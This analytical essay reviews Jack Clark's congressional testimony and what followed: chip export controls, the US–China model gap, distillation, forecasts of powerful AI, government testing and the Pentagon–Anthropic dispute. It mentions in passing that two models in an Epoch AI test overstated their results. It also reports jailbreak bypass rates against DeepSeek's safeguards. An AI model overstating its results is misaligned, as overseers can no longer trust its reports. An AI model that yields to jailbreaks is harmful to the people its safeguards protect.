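A bigger problem with the claim about dependence is that China can refuse to become dependent. Beijing licensed imports case by case, which limited how many American chips its companies could use even when Washington was willing to sell. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market. This partly supports Huang's case, since years of restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers the chance to win those customers. But it also suggests that renewed sales would not win them back.

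It is harder to show that the bans have sped Huawei up. Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on competition with China published in May 2026, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia's output doubles in that year, as its revenue recently did, Huawei's would stay about the same, which isn't what one would expect if the bans were helping Huawei. Anthropic attributes the slow progress to the equipment controls and to China's inability to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The figures are forecasts selected by a company that wants tighter controls, and they cover only one Chinese chipmaker.

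Anthropic also pointed out that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes before the controls existed. This shows that China already wanted its own chips, but the controls may still have affected its efforts.

Complaints from Chinese executives are stronger evidence. Leaders of top Chinese AI companies have named the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blamed export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. He has a motive to say this if he wants to buy chips. But if he is right, the argument for selling fails, because China could use American chips to build better models now and still develop chips of its own.

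Anthropic also objected that if Chinese companies can meet their needs at home with American chips, Huawei can export its own. Sales meant to protect America's share of the world market could then help its main competitor sell abroad.

Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, as Nvidia has in sales, and Clark's "weeks rather than years" shows that Anthropic sometimes exaggerates. On the evidence so far, the controls have caused a shortage that Huawei has not come close to filling. But Mahnken's warning at the hearing still applies. He supported controls but expected China to improve over time, and thought nobody should assume they would be enough.

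### What the gap can show

Clark told Congress in September 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind in most areas. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that estimates, which it called uncertain, put the best American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. So after another eight months of restrictions, Anthropic did not claim that the lead had grown.

The difference in safeguards is better documented. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing its restrictions, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Clark's complaint about missing safeguards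 therefore also applies to a newer model from a different company.

A gap of several months could mean that chips matter less than Anthropic believes, because Chinese engineers have found ways to do without them. It could also mean that chips matter a great deal and Chinese companies are still getting them. Anthropic takes the second view and has some evidence for it:

- Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China.
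- DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that it could not legally buy, according to US government and media reports.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Financial Times. Before November, the rules did not prevent this.

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers use distillation, collecting the outputs of American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy abilities with far less computing power than it took to develop them. A company that relies on this method will tend to stay a few months behind, because it has to wait for a new American model before it can copy it. A steady gap between American and Chinese models might therefore reflect how quickly companies can copy each other more than how many chips each has.

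Clark's request to restrict exports of some model weights would not have stopped distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services in September 2025, but fraudulent accounts get around such bans. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The White House had already issued a memo on these attacks, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. The government imposed a far blunter restriction in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

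Anthropic's position is hard to refute using only the size of the gap between US and Chinese AI, because a wide gap can be read as evidence that export controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they leak and need tightening. A fairer test is whether Chinese developers fall further behind once they lose access to rented and smuggled chips. The November rule makes that test possible, but it is far too recent to have affected any model, and the H200s that China bought last summer will make the result harder to interpret.

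### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper about 2028 used two scenarios to describe what it thought the United States could gain from tighter controls. In the first, Washington stops smuggling, restricts foreign data centres and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not get the abilities American companies release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

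Anthropic gave an example of why a lead matters. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities. This is a good argument, and it shows that even a lead of a few months can matter when defenders use the time.

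The paper is weaker on accidents. Anthropic repeated Amodei's argument that a large lead over China would leave more room for safety. But in the paper's first scenario, all the leading developers are American, and they would still be competing with one another. Neither scenario covers the possibility that worried Beall, in which the United States is comfortably ahead and loses control of the AI it has built.

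Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* he agreed with Amodei about export controls, but thought that treating China so aggressively as an adversary would not lead to good outcomes. He also regretted Amodei's commitment to racing, which Amodei justified by saying that others would go ahead regardless. One can therefore want to keep chips from China without wanting American companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can.

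Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but believes they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Events in 2026 give this view only limited support. In September, when the American lead was probably still a matter of months, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen, days after the new chip rule, the two governments pledged further cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting. Setting up a channel is much less than agreeing to limits, but China was willing to talk without a large American lead, and the new controls did not end the talks.

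### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described the second part, which Amodei published on 30 November. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wanted developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposed that governments block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

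The obvious objection to a slower pace is that China would catch up, as Mahnken had feared. Beall had argued at the hearing that each country's speed relative to the other is what matters, so the United States can take more care if it also slows China. Amodei's position combines chip controls with a slower pace in the same way. It depends on the controls working well enough to provide the extra time, and a lead of several months doesn't provide much.

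Amodei also announced that, as a first step, Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic did not stop its other work, but it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

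Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, the same share of a two-year lead that Amodei had once proposed using. But the American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. If OpenAI and Google keep going, Anthropic's delay barely reduces the American lead over China, and for the same reason it does little to slow frontier AI development.

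## The forecast and government testing, July 2025 to December 2026

Clark's forecast and his request for testing both came up near the end of the hearing, in an exchange with Ro Khanna. Khanna noted that companies took part in CAISI's testing voluntarily. He asked whether some high-risk AI should face compulsory third-party checks, even if they only verified that a company met its own standards.

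Clark thought it was too early to decide whether to require tests, and he wanted government and industry to agree on good ones first. The voluntary agreements covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyberattack. When Khanna asked for a date, Clark said it "would be ideal to have this within a year", before powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on China.

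That would leave Congress roughly six to nine months, by his forecast, to decide whether voluntary testing was enough and, if not, pass a law. Khanna's minimal version also didn't depend on agreed tests, because it would have held each company to standards the company had already written.

### Five versions of the date

Clark described the timing differently to different members.

| Occasion | Clark's words |
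|---|---|
| Opening statement | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Answer to Darin LaHood | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" |
| Answer to Seth Moulton | "very powerful systems are going to get built in single-digit years" |
| Answer to Jill Tokuda | "in several years", if Anthropic is right |
| Answer to Khanna | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

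Clark's answer to LaHood was a bolder forecast than the opening statement because it used "arrive" instead of "buildable", and a system could be buildable even if nobody built it. The answer also dropped the extra months in 2027. The answer to Moulton could not be proved wrong until the mid-2030s. With Tokuda, Clark described the country of geniuses as several years away, and thought Congress should be ready to discuss its effects on society in three or four years. In written answers that September, Clark referred to a "2026-2027 window", which adds most of another year.

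The opening statement is the fairest version to score because he had prepared it. Its window stays open until early 2027.

### How close AI has come

Anthropic's March 2025 definition, the easier of its two to meet, requires Nobel-level ability in most fields, computer use, long stretches of independent work and control of physical equipment.

The forecast has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Amodei's original example of Nobel-level ability was proving unsolved theorems, which AI systems now do. In *Import AI 480*, Clark described a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

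In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

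Theoretical physics looks similar. In a lecture published as *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark described TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems compiled by physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first received a percentage score in the high eighties, but its responses described some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked, found subtle errors in their own calculations, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. One of them, Suvrat Raju, said he knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

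But the problems on such a test are questions that someone else has already judged worth asking, and scientists often win Nobel Prizes for finding the question or inventing the method. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

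The evidence from other fields is weaker. Clark's examples from biology, viruses designed from scratch and new drug candidates, are useful work but don't show that a model matches the best biologists. So AI has probably reached the required level in mathematics and parts of physics, but nobody has shown that it has in most fields.

Models can use a computer, but they are bad at tasks that continue while they think. On Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks such as buying a ticket before it sells out, the best model succeeded 36% of the time. When the testers paused the clock while the models thought, the success rate of the strongest rose to around 70% or 80%. Models also miss much of what people see. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, which asks about things an image or video implies but doesn't show directly, people scored 93.1% and the best model 53.6%. These results fall far short of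 Amodei's 2024 standard, which was to outdo the most capable humans at a computer.

Models can now work alone for days, at least when a program can check the result. At the safety start-up Resolution, a researcher and AI agents planned the formalisation of a major theorem in geometry, and the agents then carried it out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced some 600,000 lines of Lean. Agents do less well at rebuilding a program from its compiled version and documentation. On ProgramBench, which tests this, every model scored zero in May 2026, but by autumn Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded on 18.5% of the tasks and came close on many more.

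The evidence from everyday research is also mixed. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks would need a lot of supervision, but both figures have risen very quickly.

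The physical requirement is modest because a model only has to control existing equipment. Clark reported that AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models drive a simulated humanoid robot. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which probably meets the requirement at a basic level.

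By early December 2026, AI met only parts of the March definition. The October 2024 version also required millions of fast copies, and Clark expected in his lecture that even hundreds or thousands of copies of an expert would arrive in "the next few years". Unreleased models may be closer to meeting the definition. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Clark's date now looks somewhat early, even by his own chief executive's estimate.

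The forecast was still good in one important respect, because Clark told Congress to expect enormous progress within 18 months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, was 8% in January 2025 and 67.7% when Clark gave his lecture. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

### "The singularity is here"

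Clark gave the lecture on 17 October 2026 at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that "the singularity is here". In a later newsletter he defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results.

This claim requires less than the arrival of powerful AI, though it sounds bigger. It would be met if AI produced more proofs than mathematicians could absorb, even if the same AI failed at a practical task such as buying a concert ticket in time. The writer Vernor Vinge, whom Clark quoted, described something stronger in 1993, when he wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress and create still greater intelligence ever more quickly.

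Clark's definition fits mathematics reasonably well. He noted that people now spend time working out what AI's advances mean. For science as a whole he mostly used the future tense, and he described the evidence from 2026 as "the first signs" that AI may be capable of frontier science. He also cited Anthropic's modelling, in which American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, but only if AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and spreads quickly through the economy.

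Some of the people closest to Vinge's scenario are more cautious than Clark. At the start-up Mirendil, one researcher working with AI trained a decent coding model in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing power. But the company wrote that it didn't think "we have reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement yet", meaning AI that builds better AI without people. Epoch AI's results also support caution.

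### CAISI and the June 2026 order

In his September 2025 answers, Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. He wanted it to have staff who understood both AI and national security, and access to classified computing so it could test models without revealing its methods. He also wanted it to be able to test any frontier model, American or foreign, whether or not the developer released the weights. He admitted that Anthropic knew less about national security than the government did.

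Money was already a concern at the hearing, where Tokuda said that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, faced cuts of up to 20% of its staff and more than $325 million in funding. She asked Clark whether Congress should cut or increase the funding. He praised NIST's work on standards and measurement but didn't say which he favored.

CAISI tested Chinese models, as Clark had hoped, and documented DeepSeek's weak safeguards. The larger change came in June 2026, just as Clark's year ended, when a White House executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On paper this was close to what Clark had told Khanna he wanted, except that it was an executive order, which a president can revoke more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

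It soon became doubtful that government testing was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that this amounted to licensing in practice.

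The argument is persuasive. A company that has watched the government take a competitor's best products off the market will find it hard to refuse a request for early access. In one way the arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing, because an applicant for a licence can usually find out the rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

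Clark had proposed that experts from companies and government first agree on tests, then consider whether to make them compulsory. But before any such public standard existed, the government showed that it could stop a model with export controls, which Clark had asked Congress to strengthen.

### Anthropic's move to binding tests

In his June essay, Amodei gave up the voluntary approach and proposed requiring every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a public agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or private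 organisations that the government inspects.

Amodei defended the earlier position by saying that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 which rules would help. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that requirements which hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and waited for clearer evidence. Amodei thought the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview was that evidence.

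This is a reasonable case against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker reply to Khanna, whose minimal proposal would have let companies keep changing their standards as they learned. Amodei also worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, though Clark had told one policymaker a year earlier that compulsory checks were premature.

In October 2026, on a panel in Bangkok the day before his lecture, Clark found it remarkable that his children's toys were more heavily regulated than the "literal superintelligence" he worked on, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. He added that companies could not be the only ones making these decisions. "Literal superintelligence" goes well beyond what the tests support, but Clark's position on policy had changed. In June 2025 he told Dusty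 Johnson that he had so far seen no tradeoff between safety and speed. In the lecture he called for "unusual and serious rules" and for developing the technology "slowly and deliberately".

State governments moved sooner than Congress. At the hearing, LaHood had asked about the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Clark replied that there "must be a Federal solution", built on transparency and better security at AI companies. He feared that without one, an accident would lead to extreme overregulation. When Moulton pressed the point, Clark said that states should keep the option to act if no federal framework emerged.

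Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement is close to what Khanna had suggested, but it takes effect after the date Clark gave for powerful AI.

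### Did DeepSeek have a safety policy?

Clark wanted the government to test Chinese models partly because, he said, DeepSeek did so little safety work itself. He told Raja Krishnamoorthi that the company tested for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and did no safety work beyond that. He overstated this, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 had refused a few of Anthropic's dangerous questions about biological weapons.

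Clark's September answers were more careful. He wrote that DeepSeek had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous abilities, and had not disclosed what testing it did before release. He also wrote that it had not publicly committed to "the basics of responsible model development and deployment", but DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

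A week after Clark submitted his answers, the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which included safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Publishing test results after a release is much less than a policy that sets when to test and what result would stop a release. Other Chinese developers had already gone further. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that set limits for several severe risks.

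Clark's narrower claim about DeepSeek was therefore true when he made it, but it didn't describe Chinese developers in general. Later tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also suggest that published policies don't guarantee safe models.

### Claude in government and the Pentagon dispute

Clark's third request was for faster use of AI in government, where Anthropic's own business at first went well. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

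A dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

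On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or to use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

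Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also noted that officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

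On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California court had found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. That finding doesn't fully address the fear about how Anthropic might train its next model, though the California court also saw no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own product.

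The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
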